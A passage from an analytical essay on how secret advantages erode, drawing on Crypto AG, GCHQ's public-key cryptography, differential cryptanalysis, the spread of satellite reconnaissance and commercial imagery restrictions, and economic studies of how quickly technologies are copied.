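In the early 1950s, the company's founder made a "handshake deal" that let American codebreakers decide which countries got breakable machines. The Crypto Museum, which helped journalists investigate the operation, dates the joint ownership to 12 June 1970. The purchase price was $5.75 million, according to the National Security Archive. The two agencies bought through intermediaries, and *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, reports that not even the company's employees knew who owned it. The company sold to more than 60 countries, but not to the Soviet Union or China. CIA officers later called the operation the "intelligence coup of the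 century", according to the German broadcaster DW. The CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994.

The operation also helped in at least one negotiation. In 1978, the United States used it to monitor Egypt's negotiating strategy while mediating peace talks between Egypt and Israel.

The advantage from Crypto AG probably lasted so long because the company's owners controlled the supply of machines. Japan could shut out the Americans by buying a better machine, but Crypto AG's customers were likely to buy their upgrades from Crypto AG itself. Only the public exposure on 11 February 2020 warned every customer at once, and the CIA had already sold the company by then.

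### Secret knowledge that outsiders found again

Codebreaking agencies also keep methods secret, but their monopolies ended when academics independently discovered the same methods and published them. The methods therefore became public almost as soon as outsiders discovered them.

| Method | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Lag | Secret work disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, the idea | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 1997 |
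| Public-key cipher based on prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 1997 |
| Key exchange | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | at least 3 months | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | July 1990 | about 16 years | about 1992 |

In *public-key cryptography*, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key, which is needed to decrypt it. Two people can therefore communicate in secret without first meeting to agree on a key.

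James Ellis thought of a way to communicate securely without sharing secret keys while he was at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency. The British armed forces were struggling to distribute huge quantities of secret keys, and everyone, including Ellis, assumed that secure communication required them. Then he came across a wartime telephone company report in which the listener added noise to the line and subtracted it at his own end. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that the proof that a cipher could do something similar came to him in bed one night and took a few minutes. *Non-secret encryption* dates the idea to 1969, and Ellis circulated it inside the agency in January 1970.

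He could not find a practical version, but his colleague Clifford Cocks did. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a scheme in which the recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. Anyone can encrypt a message with N, but decrypting it requires P and Q, and nobody knows a fast way to recover them from N if the primes are large enough.

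Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this, published the idea in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a practical cipher, now called RSA, in April 1977. The match was almost exact. Both ciphers turn a message M into

C = M^e mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. RSA lets the designer choose the power e, while Cocks had set it equal to N.

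The lag shrank as the academics made progress. Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to build a shared key by exchanging numbers in public. He wrote it up in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published the same method, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier. GCHQ kept its work secret for another twenty years. By then others had caught up, and disclosure mainly affected who got the credit. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

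*Differential cryptanalysis* is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and comparing the results. Some differences between the encrypted messages occur more often than they would by chance, and the attacker uses these to gradually work out the key.

It works because ciphers often mix in the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If the same key k is mixed into two messages a and b, it drops out of the difference between them:

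(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The attacker can therefore follow the difference past this step without knowing the key. The cipher then scrambles the bits with lookup tables, which produce some differences more often than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from DES, which the US government adopted as a standard in 1977. In one of the DES tables, a certain input difference produces one particular output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, whereas an even spread would give 2.

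The IBM team that designed the DES cipher knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's lookup tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened an American advantage over other countries. Outsiders discovered the method in stages. A 1988 attack on a Japanese cipher used some of the ideas, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining it. In July 1990, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) publicly described the general method.

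The sixteen-year lag was far longer than the lags for public-key cryptography, even though outsiders had an obvious target to study from 1975, when the US government published the full DES algorithm for comment. Part of the reason may be that many of them were looking for a weakness they suspected IBM had deliberately hidden in DES, rather than for the strength it was actually hiding.

### The trade-off between using a secret and keeping it

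Codebreakers can read a message without alerting its sender, but acting on it may reveal that they have broken the cipher. In May 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations. The Soviet Union then moved its diplomatic messages to ciphers that are unbreakable when used properly, and British codebreakers soon could no longer read them.

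Hughes's use of the Japanese telegrams was much harder to detect. A negotiator who knows the other side's minimum behaves much like one who is merely stubborn, and a negotiator who privately consults an AI forecaster might be just as hard to tell apart from a lucky one. Losing the argument over tonnage apparently did not alert Japan that its telegrams were being read, and it changed its ciphers only because of Yardley's book. Yardley himself had once put up posters in his office warning that making a single decoded message public could undo months of work.

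Governments can sometimes better protect their codebreaking by giving the target another explanation for how they got the information. Before attacking a convoy that Enigma messages had located, the British often sent a plane for the enemy to see, so that the attack seemed to follow from an ordinary sighting. But some uses of the intelligence have to wait until there is such an explanation, and others never happen. American prosecutors never used Venona in court, so they could charge a spy only if the FBI found other evidence. Weisband himself escaped prosecution because, as StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003) explains, a trial would have revealed too many secrets.

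The Crypto AG operation survived a more careless use of intercepts and the suspicion that followed. In April 1986 President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages on television to justify bombing Libya, which was one of the company's customers. Iran, another customer, grew suspicious and in 1992 arrested a Crypto AG salesman, who knew nothing about the company's owners, and held him for nine months. German intelligence left the partnership soon afterwards, but the CIA continued the operation for more than two decades.

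A simple model shows how much a holder gains by holding back. Suppose that each visible use has a probability p of exposing the secret, and that the holder uses it u times a year. The secret might also be lost for unrelated reasons, such as a spy, a memoir or a routine change of cipher, with a probability of about h per year. The advantage then lasts on average

T = 1 / (h + pu) years,

and the holder gets to use it u × T times. The table takes h as 10% and p as 5%, both invented.

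| Visible uses per year | Average duration | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 0 |
| 2 | 5 years | 10 |
| 10 | 1 year 8 months | 17 |

If use were the only danger (h = 0), the holder would get 1/p uses, or 20, at any pace, even over decades. But the other dangers can end the advantage while the holder waits. A holder who acts twice a year keeps the secret three times as long as one who acts ten times a year, but gets fewer uses out of it. A long monopoly can therefore mean that its holder rarely used it.

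The model treats all uses as equally valuable, which is its main weakness. A government that expects a decisive negotiation in three years might be right to save its advantage for that, if it is fairly confident the advantage will last until then.

Using a secret defensively can also leave clues. IBM's precautions were built into the published tables of DES, and outsiders worked out several of the design rules from them. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that almost any change to the cipher's structure made it much weaker. This was good evidence that the designers had known about differential cryptanalysis, but only someone who had already rediscovered the attack could recognize that evidence.

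### The successes that are still secret

The record leaves out any codebreaking success that is still secret. Ellis explains that agencies normally release such secrets only once they are sure they can gain nothing more from keeping them, so advantages that still work are the least likely to appear in the record.

Some gaps in the public record are visible in the documents themselves. NSA's account of the Soviet ciphers mentions "future successes" after 1948, but a censor has blacked out what follows. When the agency released a longer history of its Cold War work in 2008, the Wall Street Journal joked in a headline that the successes of the agency's spies were "[Redacted]" (National Security Archive, *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities*, 2008). Even old operations can stay secret for decades. Rezabek (2012), in *TICOM*, could describe in detail how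 Allied teams hunted for Germany's codebreaking secrets in 1945 only because the NSA had recently released the files. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team knew of, and he refused to answer.

Some short-lived successes must be missing too, because a government that changes its cipher after a few weeks has no reason to announce it, and Top Secret Umbra's *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History* points out that agencies avoid advertising their failures. But long-lived successes are probably the bigger omission, especially among recent cases. If an agency gained access in 2000 to as many messages as Crypto AG provided, and keeps the secret for as long, historians will not be able to count it until about 2050.

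## How did satellite reconnaissance pass from two superpowers to anyone who can pay?

For twenty months, from August 1960 to April 1962, only the United States could photograph other countries from orbit. Then the Soviet Union had spy satellites too, and almost nobody else could get detailed images until 1986, when a French company began selling pictures about as sharp as the first spy satellite photographs. These dates are more certain than most of those for codebreaking, because governments have declassified the early satellites and companies advertise what the newer ones can do.

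*Ground resolution* is the size of the smallest detail that an image shows, so a lower number means a sharper image. At a resolution of 1 metre, each dot, or pixel, covers one square metre of ground. An analyst can find an airfield at 10 metres, count the planes on it at 1 metre, and often tell their type at half a metre. Sharper images require much more data, since a square kilometre takes 10,000 pixels at 10 metres, 1 million at 1 metre and 4 million at half a metre.

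### From Corona to commercial satellites

President Eisenhower approved Corona, the first American programme to return photographs from orbit, on 7 February 1958. The press had already linked the Air Force's satellite project to spying, so he had the Air Force pretend to cancel the part that returned film, while he secretly gave that part to the CIA. According to *CORONA*, an account by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, twelve missions failed and a thirteenth worked but carried no film. The first full success, launched on 18 August 1960, dropped a capsule that an aircraft caught in mid-air the next day. The capsule held more film than all the flights of the U-2 spy plane had brought back, and the film covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory.

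The first Corona images had a resolution of about 12 metres. Later Corona cameras improved this to about 3 metres, and then to about 1.5 to 2 metres. In July 1963 the United States also began flying Gambit satellites, which photographed much smaller areas at a resolution of about 1 metre.

The Soviet Union launched its first working spy satellite, Zenit-2, on 26 April 1962. Soviet engineers had adapted the spacecraft that carried Yuri Gagarin, replacing the cosmonaut with cameras that had a resolution of roughly 10 metres. Zenit-4 followed in November 1963 and could probably show details of 1 to 2 metres.

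NASA's Landsat, launched in July 1972, gave the public its first regular satellite images of the ground. Anyone could buy them, but their 80-metre resolution was too coarse for finding a missile, though good enough to tell wheat from forest. Other governments were slow to build spy satellites of their own. China recovered its first images in 1975, Israel and France had working satellites in 1995, and Japan waited until 2003, by which time it could already buy commercial images about as good.

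France was selling satellite images before it had a spy satellite. SPOT-1, which it launched in February 1986, had a resolution of 10 metres, and within three months journalists were using its pictures of the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union began selling 5-metre images in 1987. Russia, which badly needed foreign currency, began selling 2-metre images in 1992.

American companies needed a government licence to operate imaging satellites, and the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of October 1992 made licences easier to get. In March 1994 a directive from President Clinton opened the way to commercial images with a resolution of 1 metre, but the government kept the right to restrict imaging in a crisis, a power known as *shutter control*. Space Imaging put Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with that resolution, into orbit on 24 September 1999, five months after losing an almost identical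 satellite in a launch failure.

Commercial satellite images reached a resolution of about 0.6 metres in 2001, 0.5 in 2007 and 0.3 in 2014. Coverage also grew, and in 2017 the Californian company Planet Labs had enough small satellites in orbit to photograph nearly all the world's land every day at 3 to 4 metres. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, became available commercially too. The United States launched its first operational radar spy satellite in 1988, and about nineteen years later a German satellite, TerraSAR-X, was supplying 1-metre radar images to commercial customers.

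### The lag at each resolution

The table gives launch dates for the digital satellites, whose owners usually began selling images within a few months.

| Resolution | First secret use | First rival | Rival's lag | First sale to the public | Public's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 m | Corona, August 1960 | Zenit-2, April 1962 | 20 months | SPOT-1, February 1986 | 25½ years |
| About 2 m | Gambit, July 1963 | Zenit-4, November 1963 | 4 months | Russian film images, 1992 | 29 years |
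| About 1 m | Gambit, July 1963 | By the mid-1970s | Uncertain, at most about 11 years | Ikonos, September 1999 | 36 years |
| About 0.5 m | Improved Gambit, late 1960s | Uncertain | Uncertain | WorldView-1, September 2007 | About 40 years |

The Soviet Union was less than two years behind the United States at the two coarser resolutions. At resolutions finer than 2 metres, the published figures for Soviet cameras are too unreliable to estimate a lag. The lags for public access are also approximate, and probably a little too short for digital satellites, because a film camera rated at 1 metre usually takes a sharper picture than a digital one with 1-metre pixels.

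The public's lag grew as the images got sharper. The United States went from a resolution of about 10 metres to 1 metre in three years, while the commercial market took more than thirteen. Anyone who assumed in 1986 that the lag would stay at 25 years would have expected 1-metre images to be on sale in 1988.

The Soviet Union took much longer to match American satellites that delivered pictures quickly than to match those that used film. Corona's film could take days to reach an analyst. In December 1976 the United States launched the KH-11, which sent its pictures down electronically. In 1978 a former CIA clerk, William Kampiles, sold the satellite's manual to a Soviet agent for $3,000. The Soviet Union still did not launch a comparable satellite until December 1982, six years after the United States, because having the manual did not give it the light sensors it needed.

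The United States still has a lead, though it lost its monopoly long ago. In 2019 President Trump published a secret image of an Iranian launch site, and independent analysts put its resolution at about 10 centimetres. The sharpest widely sold satellite images are at about 30. Physics makes the last step expensive. The best resolution r that a telescope can achieve from height h is about

r = 1.22 λh / D,

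where λ is the wavelength of light and D is the width of the mirror. From 500 kilometres up, a resolution of 1 metre requires a mirror at least 30 centimetres wide, but 10 centimetres requires one 3 metres wide, and therefore a very large satellite and rocket. The same limit slows the leader, which gives followers time to get closer.

### Why the public waited so long

The Soviet Union caught up quickly because it was already designing Zenit when Corona succeeded. It had the rocket family that launched Sputnik, and its engineers were building a capsule for cosmonauts that also suited Zenit. An early start shortened the lag in intercontinental missiles too. And neither superpower needed its spy satellites to make a profit.

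For a long time, no company could have run its own reconnaissance satellites. Corona satellites lasted only days or weeks, and by the NRO's count the programme flew 145 missions in less than twelve years. Launching became much cheaper per satellite once the satellites shrank. In February 2017, one Indian rocket carried 88 satellites for the company Planet, each about the size of a shoebox.

Classification kept American companies from using technology that the government had paid for. The United States did not publicly confirm having photographic spy satellites until 1978, and it did not acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office until 1992. Corona stayed secret until 1995, when the government announced the release of some 800,000 images, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*. But secrecy cannot explain the whole delay, because French engineers built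 SPOT without Corona's designs, and it was widely known by the 1970s that satellites could photograph the ground.

Government rules limited how sharp the images companies sold could be. A secret American policy of 1978 restricted civilian satellites to a resolution of 10 metres, and President Reagan lifted it only in 1988, two years after SPOT had reached that resolution. Foreign competition seems to have been the main reason the American government relaxed its limits. Once Russia was selling 2-metre images, a ban on American ones protected few secrets and cost American companies business. Permission was not the only obstacle, since Ikonos launched five and a half years after Clinton's directive.

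Companies also had to find customers. A private company took over Landsat in 1985 but struggled to sell enough images, and the 1992 law returned the programme to the government. Companies have since found buyers in farming, insurance and the media, but governments are still their most important customers. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) quotes the researcher Ollie Ballinger as saying that the American government is the satellite companies' main customer. The government therefore has influence over them even when it gives no orders.

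### Checking arms agreements from orbit

Satellites let the superpowers verify limits on each other's weapons without admitting inspectors. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. Both texts allowed each side to use "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered spy satellites without mentioning them. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or deliberately conceal weapons from them.

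These terms suited two states that each had satellites. In 1955, before either had any, the Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's proposal to let each side photograph the other from aircraft. An American monopoly on satellites would probably have made the 1972 agreements harder to reach, since the Soviet government would have had no equivalent way to check American missiles. Nearly every other government had to trust what the two superpowers told it.

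France tried to change this in May 1978, when President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to the United Nations. It would have verified treaties and watched crises on behalf of all its members. A UN group of experts reported in 1981 that the agency was technically feasible and could start by interpreting images that states gave it, then get its own receiving stations, and eventually its own satellites.

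The first stage depended on images from the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the best ones. Both opposed the agency, because each had secret capabilities to protect and would have lost some of its power to decide what other countries learned. The agency's supporters could have skipped to the last stage and paid for satellites themselves, but that was much more expensive and they never did. So when the Soviet Union acquired reconnaissance satellites, it ended the American monopoly without helping other countries, because both superpowers preferred to keep the number of countries with this capability small.

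International inspectors still depended on what governments chose to show them. In February 1993 the United States showed the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency spy satellite images of a site where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. Around 2001 the agency created its own unit to analyse commercial images. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private group in Washington, published commercial images of two undeclared Iranian nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. Independent analysts used commercial images to find China's new missile silos in 2021.

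People who cannot pay still have to choose between sharp images and recent ones. E-International Relations' *What I Learned from Geolocating 1,000 Satellite Images*, by an imagery analyst, explains that Google Earth offers free images at 30 and 50 centimetres but may not update an area for months or years. The European Sentinel and American Landsat satellites return every five to eight days, at 10 and 30 metres. The best of these free, regular images are only about as sharp as Corona's first ones. Europe launched the first Sentinel satellite with 10-metre colour images in 2015, so people who cannot pay got regular images at that resolution 55 years after Corona's first.

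### Control after the monopoly

A government can restrict satellite images for years after losing its monopoly on them if the companies that sell them depend on that government. The United States has done so by buying up images, passing laws, closing a portal that distributed images, and asking companies to withhold them.

| Restriction | Who lost access | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| US purchase of Ikonos images of Afghanistan, 2001 | Every other buyer | About two months |
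| US limit of 2 m on images of Israel and the Palestinian territories | Customers of American companies | Until 2020, with a limit of 0.4 m since |
| US suspension of a government image portal, 2025 | Ukraine | About a week |
| Planet's withholding of images of Iran, 2026 | Most of its customers | About four months |
| EU delay of images of part of the Gulf of Oman, from July 2026 | All users | 24 hours for each image |

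When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the American government bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's images of the country for just under $2 million a month. It could have tried shutter control instead, but paying avoided a likely court challenge from news organisations. According to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, Ikonos was then almost the only commercial source of such sharp images, so buying its output meant buying nearly all such images for sale.

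The limit on images of Israel comes from the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, which Congress added to the 1997 defence budget. It forbids American companies to sell images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign companies. The government set the limit at 2 metres for Israel and the Palestinian territories and kept it there until 2020, although a French satellite had been taking images of about half a metre since the end of 2011. Bianet's *Gazze'nin önce-sonra görüntüleri neyi gösteriyor, neyi gizliyor?* reports that Israel offered free high-resolution images of the territory it controlled while the American limit was in force. The rule seems to have protected little for most of its last decade.

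Ukraine's case shows how exposed a state can be when another government pays for its satellite images. *Ukraine's satellite wake-up call for Europe* (Harwood, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Ukrainian officials counted about 200 Russian satellites with military uses and one of their own. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a portal of images that Washington had bought from the American company Maxar. It restored access about a week later, after Ukraine agreed to a US ceasefire proposal. Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere and get help from European allies, but it had lost its most convenient source without warning.

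The restrictions of 2026 went further. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and in the first week of March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 9 March it extended the delay to fourteen days and the area to all of Iran. Vantor, Maxar's renamed satellite imaging business, limited who could order or buy images of parts of the Middle East. Both companies depend partly on American government contracts, but they said no government had ordered these steps, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery over concern* (2026) reports that Vantor had long restricted images of American bases.

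On 4 April Planet announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, this time at the government's request, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet told customers by email that Washington had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement" the restriction, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The restriction covered images taken from 9 March onward. Planet lifted it for Iran in early July and released about 250,000 images, which showed damage at nearly 800 military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. Restrictions on other parts of the region continued.

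Washington also asked the European Union to slow the release of its free Sentinel images. The Council of the EU's *DECISIÓN (PESC) 2026/1716 DEL CONSEJO* (2026) dates the request to 26 May and orders a 24-hour delay for part of the Gulf of Oman from 13 July. In October, Williams's *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (2026) found the same delay in both places, which the July decision did not cover.

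The harm from a delay depends on how the image is used. Someone aiming a missile at a ship needs an image from the last few hours, so a one-day delay makes it almost worthless. An analyst counting missile silos loses very little by waiting a day or even two weeks, because a silo takes months to build. Planet's indefinite blackout was much worse for independent verification, because outsiders could not know when it would end.

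The blackout also seems to have hurt the public more than the adversary it was aimed at. According to The Siasat Daily's *Chinese satellite images helped Iran target a US base*, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran got sharp images of an air base in Jordan from Chinese sources before it attacked the base on 17 July and killed three American soldiers. China denies that its companies helped, and the officials did not name the companies or claim that the Chinese government was directly involved. The account is still plausible, because Washington had sanctioned three Chinese companies in May over images that might help Iran choose targets, and Iran had an obvious reason to look for a supplier outside American influence.

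Journalists and aid groups had fewer alternatives. According to Internazionale, newsrooms turned to coarser European images, and The Economist used Sentinel radar data to check for destruction in Ukraine. Such images can show that buildings have collapsed. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion video, explains that they are much less useful for identifying what a building was or which weapon hit it. The video also warned that the restrictions hamper independent monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme.

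Each restriction gives customers a reason to look for a supplier that cannot cut them off. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026) announced that Germany had bought dedicated time on its high-resolution satellites, with the data stored in Europe. Germany might therefore not have to compete with other customers for satellite time, but Planet is still an American company, and the announcement does not settle what would happen if Washington asked it to stop serving Germany.

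NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on 2 December that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, noted that China could easily supply images of the same places.

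## How quickly are technologies copied in general, and which have resisted copying?

In ordinary industry, rivals usually learn how a new product works within about a year and can typically duplicate a major one in one to three years. A few technologies take much longer to copy. Nearly three decades passed between the first flight of an American stealth attack plane and the first flight of a rival's stealth fighter. Famous cases such as the atomic bomb, Enigma and Corona may be unusual, so the broader samples economists have collected give a better first guess about a new technology.

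### How soon rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) note that firms in nine of Mansfield's ten industries typically said rivals learned the details of new products in six to twelve months.

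These are firms' own estimates, so they leave out leaks the firms never noticed. Commercial secrecy is also weaker than government secrecy, since no competitor of GCHQ could hire away its mathematicians or buy its product and take it apart.

Firms take longer to use each other's ideas than to learn about them. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how long it takes for citations of one firm's work by other firms to peak. The lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Those figures are longer than Mansfield's partly because a citation appears only after someone has used the idea and written up the result.

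### How long copying takes

Mansfield also worked with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner to study 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they compared the innovator's costs and time with those of a legal imitator, counting everything from applied research to the start of sales. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as innovation and took 70% as long.

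Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had taken. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had specialised experience that its patents did not disclose. The sample is small, and nobody had yet imitated 14 of the 48 products, so the figures for those are the innovators' estimates.

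The 70% figure is not itself a lag, because the lag also depends on when the follower starts. Suppose the leader takes T years to develop a product, the follower starts s years after the leader, and the follower needs a fraction ρ of the leader's time. The lag is then

L = s + ρT − T.

If the leader takes four years and ρ is 0.7, a follower who starts 18 months after the leader does will finish only about four months behind. A follower who is just as good at copying but waits until a year after the leader has finished will end up 3 years and 10 months behind. An early start shortened the Soviet lag in missiles and spy satellites in the same way.

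Levin and colleagues asked research managers in about 130 industries how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The table shows the number of industries for each answer.

| Time needed | Major product, patented | Major product, unpatented | Typical product, unpatented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 6 | 22 | 67 |
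| 1 to 3 years | 64 | 89 | 39 |
| 3 to 5 years | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Over 5 years | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Impossible in useful time | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The unpatented columns are the better guide to rivalry between states, because states can ignore each other's patents. Even between firms, patents offer limited protection. In Mansfield's sample, competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

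The managers usually thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. The estimated lag of one to three years therefore applies to the nearest rivals, and is weak evidence of when everyone will have the technology.

Copying between firms also seems to have become faster. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long competitors took to enter the market after the first sale of each of 46 major products. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and some of it to larger markets. These figures show when monopolies ended, but followers may have taken longer to catch up, because a competitor can enter a market with a worse product. The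 sample also includes no products introduced after 1986.

### How long countries take to adopt

The lags are much longer for whole countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

Records often begin after a technology has arrived, so researchers have to infer the adoption date from the shape of the later growth. In Comin and Hobijn's model, use of a technology rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a curve that is still steep implies a recent arrival. An earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), estimates that merchant steamships and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

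The method is rough. In the 2008 version, nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs produced implausible dates, more than ten years before the technology existed, and the averages exclude them. The method also measures lags from invention, so even the United States has a 25-year lag for steamships. The 45-year average therefore overstates how far a typical country was behind the leader.

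Newer technologies spread faster. In the 2008 estimates, a technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the work to 31 technologies and found average lags of 14 years for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Solar power took 56 years, counted from the first silicon solar cell in 1954. That cell was far too expensive to compete with a power station, so much of the 56 years passed before there was a product worth adopting.

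A country can also adopt a technology without using it much. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

### Money and organisation in military adoption

Military innovations often spread slowly even when everyone can see that they work. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains this with his adoption-capacity theory, which holds that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much a military must reorganise to use it. The cost is easier to bear if the technology also has civilian uses. Reorganising is easier for militaries that spend more on experiments, define their mission broadly and are younger, with fewer settled habits.

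Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and by 1942 carriers were deciding battles in the Pacific, but few navies have ever operated large ones. A navy needs the ship, its aircraft and escorts, and years of practice in flying from a moving deck. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation, since an air force can drop them from bombers it already has.

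Suicide bombing is the opposite case, because it costs little but requires a large change in how a group fights. Newer groups such as Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods, did not. Ideology and the fear of losing supporters may also explain why they refused. Horowitz's measure of organisation is harder to apply in advance than his measure of cost, because it is easy to call a military flexible once it has adopted something.

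### Why stealth aircraft took so long to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made earlier battleships obsolete when it entered service in December 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later, in October 1909. German shipyards, steelworks and gunmakers already had most of the necessary skills.

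Modern weapons have more parts than older ones, and the parts affect one another in more ways. Ten components form 45 pairs that might interact, and a thousand form 499,500. Most pairs don't matter, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the work. By a widely cited American estimate, it performed 8% of the functions of the F-4 fighter of 1960 and 80% of those of the F-22 of 2000. Complex civilian products can also be hard to copy. The economist F. M. Scherer points out that the second firm to develop a new kind of airliner may have to spend as much, and take as long, as the first.

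Stealth aircraft are the Gillis' main example. A stealth aircraft scatters radar waves away from the radar that sent them and absorbs some of the rest. Its *radar cross-section*, σ, measures how strongly it reflects radar. The distance R at which a given radar can detect it follows

R ∝ σ^(1/4).

To cut the distance at which radar can detect an aircraft to a tenth, engineers must cut its radar cross-section to a ten-thousandth, and tiny faults can ruin the result. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division, recalled a test in which three slightly loose screws made the aircraft show up brightly on radar.

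The United States had no monopoly on the theory behind stealth aircraft. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published equations for how edges scatter radar waves. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971, and a Lockheed engineer used it in a program that calculated the radar cross-section of an aircraft made of flat panels. The resulting F-117 first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983. Russia's Su-57 first flew in January 2010, over 28 years after the F-117's first flight. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, about 34 years after the F-117 did.

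China had a lot of help from espionage. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal data on American military aircraft, including the F-22. But engine drawings don't show how to manufacture turbine blades that last for thousands of hours, and China's early J-20 fighters flew with Russian engines.

The 34-year gap between the F-117 and China's J-20 exaggerates how hard stealth aircraft were to copy. The Soviet Union collapsed eight years after the F-117 entered service, and Russia then had little money for new aircraft. China was much poorer in 1983 and had no comparable aircraft industry. The J-20 is also closer to the F-22, which entered service in December 2005, about twelve years before the J-20. Outsiders can't measure the J-20's radar cross-section, so even the twelve-year gap is based on the assumption that the two aircraft are roughly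 equal.

### Soviet computers and a lead that grew

The Soviet Union was a strong follower in early computing. It had a working electronic computer by 1951, and its BESM machine was among the fastest in Europe a few years later. By the 1980s, Western specialists commonly put it five to fifteen years behind, depending on the product.

The Soviet Union copied IBM's computers but did not catch up. IBM began delivering its System/360, a family of computers that could run the same programs, in 1965. In December 1967 the Soviet government decided to build its own compatible family so that it could use Western software, and the first machines appeared in the early 1970s. By then IBM was selling the next generation. The Soviet Union later copied that too, but it started each copy from a finished American product, so it was in the position of the late starter in the formula above.

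Computers also improved so quickly that a longer lag was disproportionately costly. If performance for a given price doubles every two years, a follower L years behind gets

2^(−L/2)

times the leader's performance for its money. At three years behind, the leader's machines are 2.8 times as good. At ten years behind, they are 32 times as good.

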